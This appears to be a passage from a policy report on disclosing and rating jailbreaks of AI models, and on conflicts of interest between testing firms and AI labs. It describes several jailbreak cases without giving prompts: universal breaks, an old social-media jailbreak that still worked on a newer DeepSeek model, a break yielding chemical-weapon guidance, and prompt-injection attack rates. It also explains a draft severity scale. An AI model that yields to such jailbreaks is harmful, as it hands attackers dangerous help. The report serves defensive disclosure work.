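Moussouris was partly wrong to say the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed", since the new classifier blocked it. But she had predicted that any attempt to fix it would weaken the model for defenders, and Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. In July, Moussouris complained in a follow-up that the restored Fable was still slowing defenders down.

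Even when a finding is minor, it can be unclear how a lab should respond. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi agreed that there had been no jailbreak but thought Anthropic should have taken Fable down when the government asked.

### What the case changes for publishers

Before June 2026, a firm that published a narrow jailbreak risked annoying the lab or looking foolish. Now it also has to consider that officials might restrict the model. The severity of the finding may not be a good predictor of whether they will. Davies described malicious answers and multi-step malicious actions, which sound worse than Amazon's repaired code, yet it was Amazon's report that led to the controls. Who reported the finding and how it reached senior officials probably mattered a great deal.

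A report should therefore make sense to someone who reads only its first page. The writer should state there how many tasks the jailbreak unlocked, whether weaker models can do the same tasks, whether any software flaws it exposed were already known, and when the lab was told. According to Moussouris, Amazon's researchers tried their requests on a Claude Opus model as well as on Fable and Mythos. Putting a comparison like this on the first page could help officials distinguish a failed safeguard from a new danger.

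Telling a government privately also prevents anyone outside the conversation from correcting an error. The government acted on Amazon's paper, which was still unpublished when Moussouris later discussed it on the podcast Security Conversations. If Amazon had published a summary without the prompts, other experts could at least have questioned the reasoning.

Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the controls could also make labs less willing to discuss vulnerabilities with the government, because Anthropic's openness seemed to have backfired. So far, Anthropic has instead promised to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly and notify the appropriate officials, so the government may hear about a serious jailbreak that someone reports to Anthropic.

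### What publishers held back afterwards

In July 2026, Pliny said he had a universal jailbreak but would not release the method, because he feared "more model bans". He had publicised his earlier breaks immediately. Withholding this one may have been responsible, but it also made his claim harder to check than his earlier screenshots. He could have let the affected lab or a government institute confirm that the method worked without making it public.

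Organisations with more data have released parts of it, as Gray Swan did with the weaker attacks from its 2026 competition. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI gave its cost estimates and said that every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack with existing defences. Labs can act on the information about attack classes without FAR.AI giving anyone a finished jailbreak.

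FAR.AI's general rule, set out in *Security Stress Test*, is to tell developers about flaws they can fix and to share unpatched or unfixable ones with the wider community. Its May 2026 tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro show why it treats the two kinds of flaw differently. The model refused every harmful request that FAR.AI made directly. But a jailbreak posted on social media for an older model, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked unchanged on every harmful request in the test and took about 15 minutes of effort.

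DeepSeek had evidently not dealt with this jailbreak despite the publicity. FAR.AI attacked the model through DeepSeek's own service, where the company could have added a filter. DeepSeek could also have tested the new model against the old jailbreak before releasing it.

FAR.AI's post does have a drawback, because it tells potential attackers that an old jailbreak is worth looking for. That drawback is probably small when anyone could try the same text in a few minutes. The post also warns companies planning to build on the model that they will need their own safeguards.

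### Where to report a jailbreak

Labs' bounty programmes pay outsiders for reporting flaws, but many exclude jailbreaks or require testers to stay silent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reviewed the main reporting options in August 2026. Both have an interest in better treatment for testers, since Gleave runs FAR.AI and Barton-Cooper has reported universal jailbreaks himself.

| Developer | Route for outsiders | Main conditions |
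|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bounty for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | OpenAI must accept the applicant; confidentiality agreement covers all findings |
| Anthropic | Bounty for the same risks | Anthropic must accept the applicant; confidentiality continues even after a fix |
| Anthropic | HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Open to anyone; unpaid; no confidentiality agreement |
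| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form | No way to describe the method; no promise of action |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | Safety email address | Bounty programme excludes model issues |
| Meta | No dedicated route | Vulnerability programme excludes jailbreaks |

The confidentiality agreements are broad. OpenAI's covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Someone who discovers that the same jailbreak works on a competitor's model may not be free to warn the competitor. Labs have a good reason to keep a dangerous prompt secret, perhaps permanently, but that reason doesn't extend to the fact that a jailbreak existed and the lab has fixed it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and letting them tell governments and other affected labs sooner.

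Anthropic's newer programme on HackerOne, a company that handles flaw reports for other organisations, is much closer to the usual practice for disclosing software flaws. Researchers can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they can report the same jailbreak to other labs. Anthropic announced the programme at the end of the export-control dispute, along with a plan to monitor important reporting channels around the clock. But the programme covers only cyber jailbreaks, so a researcher with a biological jailbreak still has to accept the stricter terms or find another route.

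Even a report sent to a published address may get no substantive reply. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI's safety address a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage labs from acknowledging reports, because a record of a known danger could later help someone prove negligence. That is plausible, but an outsider could not distinguish it from a shortage of staff to answer reports.

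A coordinator such as CERT/CC could at least give the researcher somebody else to contact. FLARE-AI, the reporting tool that Zhu and colleagues released in July 2026, prepares one report for several labs, coordinators and incident databases. It has six required fields, with up to 30 for people who want to give more detail. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it feeds reports directly into CERT/CC's process, but at its release Zhu and colleagues called it a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations. A researcher should download the finished report and confirm that each recipient has received it.

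Barton-Cooper and Gleave want to go further and create an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would check reports, notify every affected lab and the relevant governments at once, set a deadline for publication, and pay the finder from a fund supported by the labs. Labs would no longer be told one at a time, but storing many working jailbreaks in one place would make the clearinghouse a target for thieves. After June, some labs may also dislike governments hearing about a flaw as soon as they do. The White House launched a federal clearinghouse in July, but it covers flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

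Researchers also need legal protection. Testing a model for harmful answers usually breaks the lab's usage rules, so reporting a jailbreak could mean admitting to a violation. A safe harbour is a promise not to punish researchers who act in good faith and follow agreed rules. Many labs offer one for ordinary security research, but it may not apply if their programmes exclude jailbreaks. Longpre and other FLARE-AI researchers have argued for legal protection for good-faith work and for extending coordinated disclosure to safety problems as well as security flaws. Transluce puts some pressure on labs by reserving the right to give no advance notice to those that offer no safe harbour or that retaliate against testers.

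### Early or delayed publication

The usual argument for early publication, that embarrassment makes companies act, has some support. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened its cyber programme because of outside pressure, and they point out that its programme for biological and chemical weapons, where the risk is no smaller, remains closed. But that pressure came from a government that had taken the product off the market. An ordinary blog post puts much less pressure on a company, as the jailbreak that still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows.

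Another argument for publishing is that attackers already know the techniques, so secrecy hurts only defenders. This is reasonable for a jailbreak that has circulated on social media for months, but much weaker for a new one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak models. A group that needs training would benefit from a ready-made method, even if more expert attackers would not.

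Early publication also lets customers choose a safer model. The model's name, the type of harm and a success rate are enough for that, and very few customers need the prompt. A testing firm can therefore leave the method out of its launch post and still get most of the commercial benefit. The main drawback is that outsiders can't check the claim, but the firm can partly make up for this by giving the prompts to an independent tester.

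The best argument for delay is that labs can use the time. Anthropic had its new classifier ready within 18 days, while dealing with a national controversy. But delay without a deadline gives a lab a reason to do nothing. If Barton-Cooper had applied Transluce's 60-day limit to his report to xAI, he could have announced that the jailbreak existed before the end of 2025. He and Gleave described the unanswered report in August 2026, about ten months after he sent it.

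Someone who finds a serious jailbreak of a hosted model should normally tell every affected lab at once, set a publication date no more than 60 days away, and publish the result on that date even if a lab hasn't replied. The prompts should stay private for as long as they work. A few days' notice is usually enough for a narrow jailbreak that produces only widely available information. If people have already downloaded the model, the finder should warn the companies that run it and describe the weakness publicly in general terms, because waiting for the developer won't protect anyone who uses an existing copy.

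## How to rate the severity of a published jailbreak

0DIN reported that 11 jailbreaks had worked on Fable 5 but didn't describe what any of them obtained. The count would be 11 whether all of them produced textbook material or one produced a new way into a power company's network. Calling a model "broken" doesn't convey severity either. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports that in June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. If someone can eventually break any model, readers need to know how serious a particular break is.

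Labs and governments had no agreed way to describe the severity of a jailbreak when the dispute over Fable 5 began. Anthropic complained afterwards that developers had no standard for deciding which findings to deal with first, and that governments had no standard for deciding when to act.

### How software security rates flaws

Security teams score software flaws from 0 to 10 using a standard called the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). FIRST, a nonprofit association of incident response teams, owns the system. In the current version, 4.0, scores depend on both how easily someone could exploit a flaw and how much damage that would do, as Intigriti's *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security* explains.

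CVSS gave vendors, customers and regulators a common way to describe severity, but it proved a poor guide to what to fix first. A base score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or whether the affected machine is reachable from the internet. Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing flaws by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing them at random. A newer system, EPSS, estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw within 30 days, and using it can reportedly cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS and adopted a decision method based on more of the circumstances.

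### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for jailbreaks, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It was developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
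|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the output takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | No further than existing tools (0) | Expert-level output, or much faster work for experts, with severe consequences (4) |
| Breadth | How many distinct offensive tasks the technique works on | A single vulnerability (0) | Many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and prompting skill it takes to produce a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
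| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential (0) | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that discoverability also has an intermediate level, for techniques that standard red-teaming would find.

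Capability gain depends on how much the output adds to someone's ability to attack computers, while ease of weaponization depends on how much prompting skill the attacker needs. A jailbreak that takes a specialist days of prompting but produces a new exploit would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. Wrong answers lower the capability gain because the attacker may still need an expert to pick out the few outputs that work.

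The assessor adds the four scores and uses a table on Anthropic's page to convert the total into one of five levels. These run from CJS-0, which means no severity and which Anthropic also calls "Informational", through Low, Medium and High to CJS-4, which is Critical. CVSS uses the same five names. Each CJS level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below, though Anthropic doesn't give an exact multiple. Its example of CJS-4, as Mitchell describes it, is a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, a very common attack on databases, gets CJS-0 because ordinary tutorials already contain it.

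Adding the scores makes sense if each point means the danger is a few times greater, because adding points then multiplies the danger. As a made-up example, if every point tripled the danger, a jailbreak with three more points than another would be 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as dangerous.

If a jailbreak gives attackers no capability gain, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. Without this rule, a useless jailbreak that was public, easy to use and worked on everything would get a high total. CVSS similarly gives 0 to a flaw with no impact, however easy it is to exploit.

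Adding the scores can still give very different jailbreaks the same total. One that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on everything else ties with one that scores 1 on each axis. The first could help an expert attacker do severe harm, while the second is mediocre on every axis.

Anthropic lets assessors raise the calculated level when it understates the real risk. They may do this when a single output is dangerous enough on its own, when nobody can fix the problem soon, or when the jailbreak becomes much worse in combination with another known weakness. They cannot lower the level, which prevents a lab from explaining away an embarrassing score.

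### The same output in 2021 and today

In Anthropic's main example, a jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell, a real flaw in widely used logging software that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Anthropic sets two versions of the example in December 2021 and assumes that no other tool or model could have found the flaw, so the jailbreak has a large capability gain. The third version uses a present-day model. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the level falls to CJS-0, even though the model's output is the same in all three versions.

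Log4Shell has had a CVSS base score of 10 since 2021 because CVSS rates the flaw itself. CJS rates what an attacker gains from a jailbreak, which can change from month to month, so anyone who quotes a CJS level should give the date of the assessment and the tools used for comparison. The rule against lowering a level applies only within one assessment, so a later assessment can give a lower level.

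The example also shows why assessors need to be able to raise a level. A jailbreak that found only Log4Shell would score 0 for breadth because it worked on a single vulnerability, but in 2021 that vulnerability alone would have justified an emergency response. Anthropic's first reason for raising a level covers this case almost exactly.

But a jailbreak's score can fall while the world becomes more dangerous. Log4Shell was probably most dangerous just after it became public, when attackers everywhere knew about it and many companies hadn't yet patched their servers. A jailbreak that got a model to find it then would have scored lower than one that did so a month earlier, because attackers no longer needed a model to find it.

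### Scoring a published claim

0DIN's claim about Fable 5 can't be scored on any axis. Capability gain and breadth depend on what the 11 jailbreaks obtained, which the firm didn't report. Ease of weaponization depends partly on the number of tries, which it also didn't report. Discoverability depends on which techniques in the firm's catalogue were already public.

FAR.AI gave more detail about its jailbreak of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in *Security Stress Test*. The scores below are an outside reading of the evidence, not a rating by FAR.AI or Anthropic, and cover only the cyberattack part of the test.

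Discoverability gets the maximum score because the jailbreak had already circulated on social media for an older model. Breadth also looks high, since FAR.AI reports success rates of 98 to 100% in every domain it tested, but a firm score would require the number of distinct cyber tasks. Ease of weaponization is probably high because reusing the old text took only about 15 minutes. However, that covers only the effort needed to get answers, and someone would have to test those answers to find out how much more effort a working attack takes.

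There is too little evidence to score capability gain. A success rate near 100% shows that the model almost always complied, but not that it gave attackers anything new. To show a gain, testers would have to establish that its answers go beyond what scanners, public exploit tools and other models can produce. Those models should include the older DeepSeek model, because the same jailbreak already worked on it.

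The missing score for capability gain could determine the whole rating. A public prompt that works on nearly everything closely resembles Anthropic's example of CJS-4. With any capability gain, the DeepSeek jailbreak would start with high scores on three axes, and an assessor could also raise the level because nobody can repair copies that people have already downloaded. The jailbreak would be CJS-0 if it provided no gain. A testing firm that wants its finding taken seriously should therefore also run the same tasks through other tools.

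### Who decides what counts as a gain

The developers who drafted the scale also build the models it would rate. The rule against lowering a level limits their discretion only after they have scored the four axes, so a lab can end the assessment before the rule applies by scoring capability gain as zero.

The Amazon finding that led to the June export controls is a good test case. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models matched what Fable 5 had done. On that evidence there was no capability gain, so the finding would rate as informational on a scale that Anthropic later helped to write. That rating may well be right, and Amazon, which reported the finding, is also one of the partners drafting the scale. Still, an outside body should choose and run the comparison models, because the result can depend on which ones the assessor picks.

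Anthropic compares a jailbreak with existing tools because defenders need to find flaws too. If many available models can already find a flaw, blocking Fable 5 from finding it would hinder the people trying to fix it and barely slow attackers. For the same reason, Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to stop the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, while searches that other tools can already do count as low-risk.

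Choosing a baseline is difficult because other models keep improving. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, calls the choice an open question in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). Another of its reports notes that an advanced cyber capability today may later become "commonplace defensive practice".

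A rising baseline also means that one lab's weak safeguards can lower the severity scores of jailbreaks on other labs' models. If a lab releases a powerful model that helps with almost any attack, other labs can truthfully say that a jailbreak of their own models gives attackers nothing new. The subtitle of *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest ...", describes this problem well.

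Jailbreaks that work on several labs' models could be even harder to rate. Anthropic's definition compares the output with what attackers can get from publicly deployed tools, but doesn't distinguish what those tools provide without a jailbreak from what they provide only with one. If a new jailbreak worked on every leading model, each lab could cite the others' models as proof that attackers had gained nothing. An assessor should compare the output with what was available before anyone had the new technique.

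### How publication changes the score

A technique scores 0 for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and the maximum if anybody can look it up. A testing firm can therefore raise the severity rating of its own finding by publishing the method. This makes sense when the lab is deciding how quickly to respond, because more people can now carry out the attack. But the rating is a bad measure of how impressive the firm's work was, and it could reward a firm that wants to advertise a High or Critical finding.

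The axis also gives labs a reason to prefer secrecy, because a confidentiality agreement can keep the score down even if others could find the same weakness independently. Anthropic partly allows for this by giving the maximum score to techniques that are very easy to find, but nobody can be sure how many other people have found a given technique.

CVSS handles the problem better because publishing a working exploit can change the threat-adjusted score but not the base score. A publisher can do something similar with CJS by reporting all four scores separately and stating whether the technique was public before its own announcement. Readers could then ignore discoverability when comparing two firms' findings, and a lab could include it when deciding what to fix first.

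### What the scale leaves out

CJS covers only cyber misuse, so it can't rate NeuralTrust's petrol-bomb instructions or Barton-Cooper's unanswered report to xAI about a chemical weapon. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes the chance that one attempt will break a model's chemical or biological safeguards. In November 2026, the figures for Google's Gemini 4 Neon were 5.7% and 6.2%. These rates don't measure how useful the answers would be to someone making a weapon.

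The four axes could probably be adapted to biology and chemistry, but capability gain would be much harder to measure because testers can run an exploit on a spare computer but should not follow a weapon recipe to see if it works. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to a similar gap in Anthropic's reporting programmes, whose open channel covers only cyber jailbreaks.

Anthropic also excludes techniques that reveal a model's system prompt, which it publishes anyway, so part of what Pliny posted about Fable 5 wouldn't receive a score.

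Resilient Cyber instead criticizes the four axes for ignoring where a company has deployed the model. The same jailbreak could embarrass a shop that runs a customer-service chatbot but do enormous damage at a company whose agent controls its servers. Companies would have to adjust for this themselves, and Resilient Cyber doubts that most will, because few did so with CVSS. A buyer should treat a CJS level as a starting point and then consider what data and tools its own system can access.

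### Competing scales and later versions

Resilient Cyber also doubts that people will trust a scale that the rated companies maintain. It would prefer a broader body such as OWASP, the nonprofit known for its lists of software risks, which is developing its own AI Vulnerability Scoring System. That system covers jailbreaks and other problems, such as poisoned training data and misbehaving agents. The article's author is a founding member of the project, as are representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The labs would therefore still take part, but alongside government agencies and customers.

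0DIN uses its own score to sort the hundreds of jailbreak submissions it receives each month, according to its *JEF Framework Expansion*. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* explains that severity rises with the number of models and vendors affected, and with how easily an attacker can redirect the technique. This helps a firm decide which labs to warn. But a jailbreak that extracts public information from ten models would score highly for reach on 0DIN's scale and still be CJS-0, so a reader needs to know which scale a firm has used.

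A few days before Anthropic outlined its criteria, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposed that the US government rate jailbreaks. CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other labs' models and judge it on four axes. Three of these, "universality", "unlocks" and "diffusion", roughly correspond to breadth, capability gain and discoverability. The fourth, "depth", measures whether the jailbreak works for a single answer, a longer conversation or an agent's extended task. CJS has no separate axis for depth, although it matters for a model that can carry out an attack by itself. The UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak of Fable 5, for example, worked on single questions well before it worked on multi-step tasks.

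Government testers would have less reason than a lab to score a finding as zero. But they might have political reasons to score it too high, and the public would need to see the evidence behind their rating.

*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style system in November that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match three of the axes in Anthropic's draft, so the proposal is probably its successor. The Forum represents more labs than just Anthropic, but the system would still grade jailbreaks of those labs' own models.

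It is unclear whether the US government will use any of these scales. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models in August but decided not to publish it. A testing firm therefore can't know whether officials would consider a CJS-0 finding harmless.

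## How public attacks affect a firm's work with the labs

Testing firms publicly attack models made by labs that are also potential clients. Holmes reports in *Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have hired Irregular to test how people might use their models for cyberattacks or fraud. A firm that wants such work has to consider how a lab will react to its next announcement, and once hired, it may need the lab's permission to publish.

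| | Firm that attacks from outside | Firm that works with the labs |
|---|---|---|
| Usual clients | Businesses that use the labs' models | The labs, and often other businesses too |
| What it can test | Released products | Early versions as well, sometimes without safeguards |
| What it can publish | Whatever it finds, on launch day if it likes | What its contract or partnership allows |
| Whose approval it needs | Nobody's | Often the lab's |
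| Main risks | Restricted accounts, and disputes over which system it tested | Losing the lab's business, and looking partial |

An outside firm's testers usually break a lab's usage rules, so they depend on the lab's tolerance. The lab can close their accounts. OpenAI also gives a more cautious model to accounts it considers higher risk, and a firm that sends thousands of attacks could easily have one of them. The firm's success rate would then understate how often attacks work from an ordinary account, and the firm might never find out.

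A firm that works for a lab can see much more than SPLX, which saw only the released version of GPT-5. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company gave outside assessors early versions of the model. Those working on cybersecurity and biology tested it with and without safeguards, and several organisations could read its reasoning.

Assessors can also change a lab's plans before a release, while a blog post published after launch comes too late to affect that release. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, outside reviewers criticised its tests of how dangerous someone could make the models by retraining them. OpenAI changed the tests, recorded which recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected the rest.

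### What OpenAI's contracts allow

OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with these assessors. One excerpt allows an assessor to publish its work for research or education if the publication isn't commercial, reveals nothing confidential and has OpenAI's written approval. Confidential information includes the assessor's own results, the output of unreleased models and the contract's terms. Under these terms, SPLX's post on GPT-5 would almost certainly count as commercial.

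Another, less strict excerpt lets a researcher publish non-commercial results from a released version of a model without OpenAI's approval, and ends most confidentiality duties after two years. An assessor with this contract could repeat its attacks on launch day and publish the ones that still worked, but it would need approval to describe an attack that had worked only on an early version. That requirement is often reasonable, because OpenAI may have fixed the weakness, but the public may not learn how many problems the assessors found.

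The excerpts don't clearly stop a firm from attacking the released model as a separate project, but they bar it from using confidential information "in any way, commercially or otherwise", except to do its work for OpenAI. If a firm spent a month with an early version and then broke the public one in an hour, OpenAI could argue that the firm had used what it learned under contract. A cautious firm would probably ask OpenAI first or not publish.

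OpenAI says that it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and that payment never depends on the results. Irregular and two nonprofit evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, have published assessments after such a review. The payment promise is valuable, but OpenAI can still give the next contract to someone else. Outsiders also can't tell how much OpenAI's reviewers changed or held back.

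These terms apply to what OpenAI calls third-party assessments, which it distinguishes from red-teaming, so its contracts with red-teamers may differ. A buyer should ask any firm that ranks models whether it works for the labs it ranks and whether those labs approved the text. The contract's terms may be confidential, so before signing, a firm should negotiate the right to answer both questions.

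### Gray Swan and its sponsors

Gray Swan works with the labs more openly than a private contractor would. It thanked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, other labs and the UK AI Security Institute for sponsoring its 2025 competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute and several labs also sponsored the second competition. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta helped design its scenarios.

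Only nine of the paper's 31 authors came from Gray Swan. Eleven came from Meta, three each from OpenAI, Anthropic and CAISI, and two from the UK AI Security Institute. More than half therefore worked for labs whose models the paper ranks.

This arrangement gives Gray Swan prize money, advice on realistic scenarios and a collection of attacks it can use in later products and tests. The labs get hundreds of attackers for much less than it would cost to employ them, along with the attacks that beat their models. CAISI says it will use the data to improve its security measurements and advise on later competitions.

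Control over the attack data has become stricter. In 2025 every sponsoring lab received the full set of attacks, including those that had worked against its rivals' models, so that it could build tests for its next models. In 2026 each participating lab received only the attacks on its own models and on models with downloadable weights.

The earlier policy may help explain why Claude models later reached nearly the top score on the benchmark that Gray Swan built from its first competition, since Anthropic could have trained on the attacks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind should have had the same opportunity, which makes comparisons between the three labs fairer.

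The 2026 ranking doesn't follow the labs' involvement in the study. Neither Google nor xAI had authors on the paper. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came last, but Dziemian and colleagues put xAI's Grok 4 in the top tier with the Claude and GPT models. Amazon helped design the scenarios, yet its Nova 1 Premier was one of the models most vulnerable to the collected attacks. Meta had eleven authors on the paper, but its SecAlign belonged to a group of downloadable models that the paper calls generally less robust.

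The choice of scenarios could still have affected the size of the gaps. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time when it operated a computer through the screen, nearly twice its rate with other tools. Without the eight computer scenarios it would still have come last, but by much less. An organiser that lets labs help with the design should publish the results for each type of scenario, as Gray Swan did.

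Hidden model names, which in 2026 differed for each participant, protect only the attacking stage and could not stop a lab's employees from influencing how the paper described the results. Co-authors normally have to approve a text before publication, so each of the three labs probably could object to the wording. In 2025, some labs also kept their models anonymous in the results, a choice that SPLX never gave OpenAI.

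Gray Swan also has a personal tie to OpenAI through Zico Kolter, a senior author of the 2026 paper. He co-founded Gray Swan and is its chief technical adviser, according to Datadog's speaker profile, *Zico Kolter*. He also sits on OpenAI's board and, according to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, chairs the committee overseeing safety and security across OpenAI. He therefore helps supervise the safety work of a lab whose models his company tests.

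Gray Swan's published results don't appear to favour OpenAI, since a Claude model came first in both competitions. But the paper's author list gives only Gray Swan as Kolter's affiliation, and a buyer comparing GPT with Claude would also want to know about his role at OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation handled a similar conflict better when Paul Christiano, a government adviser at CAISI, joined the same committee as Kolter. It stated that Christiano would take no part in OpenAI matters or any model evaluations in his government role. A testing firm could publish a similar rule for its founders and advisers.

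### What a lab's name is worth

The labs' trust helps Gray Swan sell to everyone else. *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026) announced a $40 million investment in the company in May, but its text names only Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users. FinTech Global's *Gray Swan raises $40m to secure AI at the frontier* reports that 11 recent system cards had cited Gray Swan, and that the company would spend some of the money on closer relationships with the labs.

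Wing Venture Capital's *Investing in Gray Swan* explains why an investor would care about system cards. Labs now have to document how they tested a model against misuse, and Wing believes that other companies' security teams are starting to expect the same for every AI system they use. Wing co-led the investment, so it has a financial reason to believe this. If Wing is right, a firm that offends a lab could lose much more in business from other companies than in fees from the lab.

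That gives Gray Swan a reason to be gentle, but its record with Google suggests that it still publishes damaging results about sponsors. Google DeepMind co-sponsored the 2025 competition, but Gray Swan named Gemini 2.5 Pro as the worst model in 2026, and in November it published how often attacks got past Gemini 4 Neon's chemical and biological safeguards.

### When a lab publishes a firm's benchmark

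Labs build their own reputations with these results. Anthropic cited a Gray Swan benchmark in November 2025 to show that Claude Opus 4.5 was harder to hijack than its rivals, and made a similar comparison for Opus 5 in July 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports that attackers given up to 15 tries succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic built the benchmark with Gray Swan and other partners. It writes in the card that "we selected 1,130 attacks" and "We evaluated Claude models", and elsewhere that it ran most of its evaluations in-house. So Anthropic probably ran the comparison itself, including the tests of its competitors' models, although "we" might include its partners.

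Coverage of the result left out this detail. The Decoder described it as a test "by security firm Gray Swan". Schneier reproduced Anthropic's paragraph, which doesn't mention who ran the test, and added only a few words of comment. Readers of either could easily have thought that an independent firm had ranked the models. It would be more accurate to say that Anthropic had reported results from a benchmark it helped build, which used attacks from Gray Swan's competition.

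As in the June competition, the test conditions gave Anthropic no obvious advantage. The selection of attacks is harder to assess. Anthropic says the 1,130 selected attacks worked well across several target models. This criterion excludes attacks that beat only one model, so the benchmark could miss a weakness specific to Claude or GPT.

If Anthropic chose the attacks for the benchmark, it must have seen those that had worked on its rivals' models. Gray Swan's data policy for the earlier 2026 competition would not have allowed that, so either the policy changed for the later round or someone else chose the attacks. Anthropic doesn't mention in its account of the benchmark whether it kept the attacks out of its training data.

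Memorised attacks are unlikely to explain the whole result. Anthropic also tested Opus 5 on computer tasks with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which optimised its attacks directly against the test scenarios. Only 0.54% of attempts succeeded, and all the successes were in one of the 14 scenarios.

OpenAI has published its own results for the same GPT models. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Anthropic's rate for one try against Sol was 3.1%, close to OpenAI's figure. But Luna, the safest of the three in OpenAI's tests, was by far the weakest in Anthropic's when attackers had 15 tries.

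The tests used different attacks and attempt budgets, so the labs could both be right. But a company choosing between the three models would reach opposite conclusions depending on which lab's system card it read. It should run its own test or ask for results from someone who doesn't sell any of the models.

Labs can also leave out results they don't like. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 contained no figures equivalent to Promptfoo's unfavourable multi-turn results. Anthropic's results from Shade in coding tasks cover only Claude models, not rivals. Anthropic did include an unflattering comparison, in which Opus 5 had an attack success rate of 0.56% and the older Sonnet 5 only 0.31%.

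A testing firm can prevent much of this confusion by running the benchmark itself and publishing every model's score on the same day. If a lab insists on running it, the firm can allow its name to be used only with a clear statement of who chose the attacks, who ran the models and who saw the results before publication.

### When people from the labs invest, or a lab buys the firm

Testing and protection firms also take money from people at the labs. Nolan (2026), in *White Circle raises $11 million to stop AI models from going rogue*, reports that leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Mistral have backed a Paris start-up that sells AI safety tools to businesses. These investors may have backed the firm because they think its product is good, but a buyer should still know about them before relying on the firm's view of those labs' models.

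A purchase gives a lab much more control. On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying Promptfoo and planned to build the firm's attack tools into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents. Promptfoo had only 23 employees, but Webster and D'Angelo said in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used its software and that teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500 relied on it.

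Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised to keep the software open source and to keep supporting other labs' models. This is a real protection, because anyone can inspect the code, run it and notice if the attacks on OpenAI's models become weaker. By June OpenAI was winding down its own evaluation product, Evals, and recommending that Evals users move to Promptfoo (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI therefore also has a commercial reason to keep the tool working well.

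Neither promise covers the firm's published criticism. VentureBeat could fairly call Promptfoo's test of GPT-5.2 independent. If Promptfoo tested a newer GPT model under OpenAI's ownership, OpenAI would be testing its own model, and a comparison with Claude or Gemini would have the same problem as Anthropic's. Promptfoo might also publish fewer such tests, and hardly anyone would notice. Customers who want an outside opinion can run the open-source software themselves or pay a firm that OpenAI doesn't own to run it.

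### Whether attacks win or lose lab work

Promptfoo is the clearest example of a firm that criticised a lab's model and then did well with that lab. Its unfavourable results for GPT-5.2 evidently didn't deter OpenAI. They may not have helped either, since OpenAI's announcement emphasised the firm's engineering skill and large customers and didn't mention the test.

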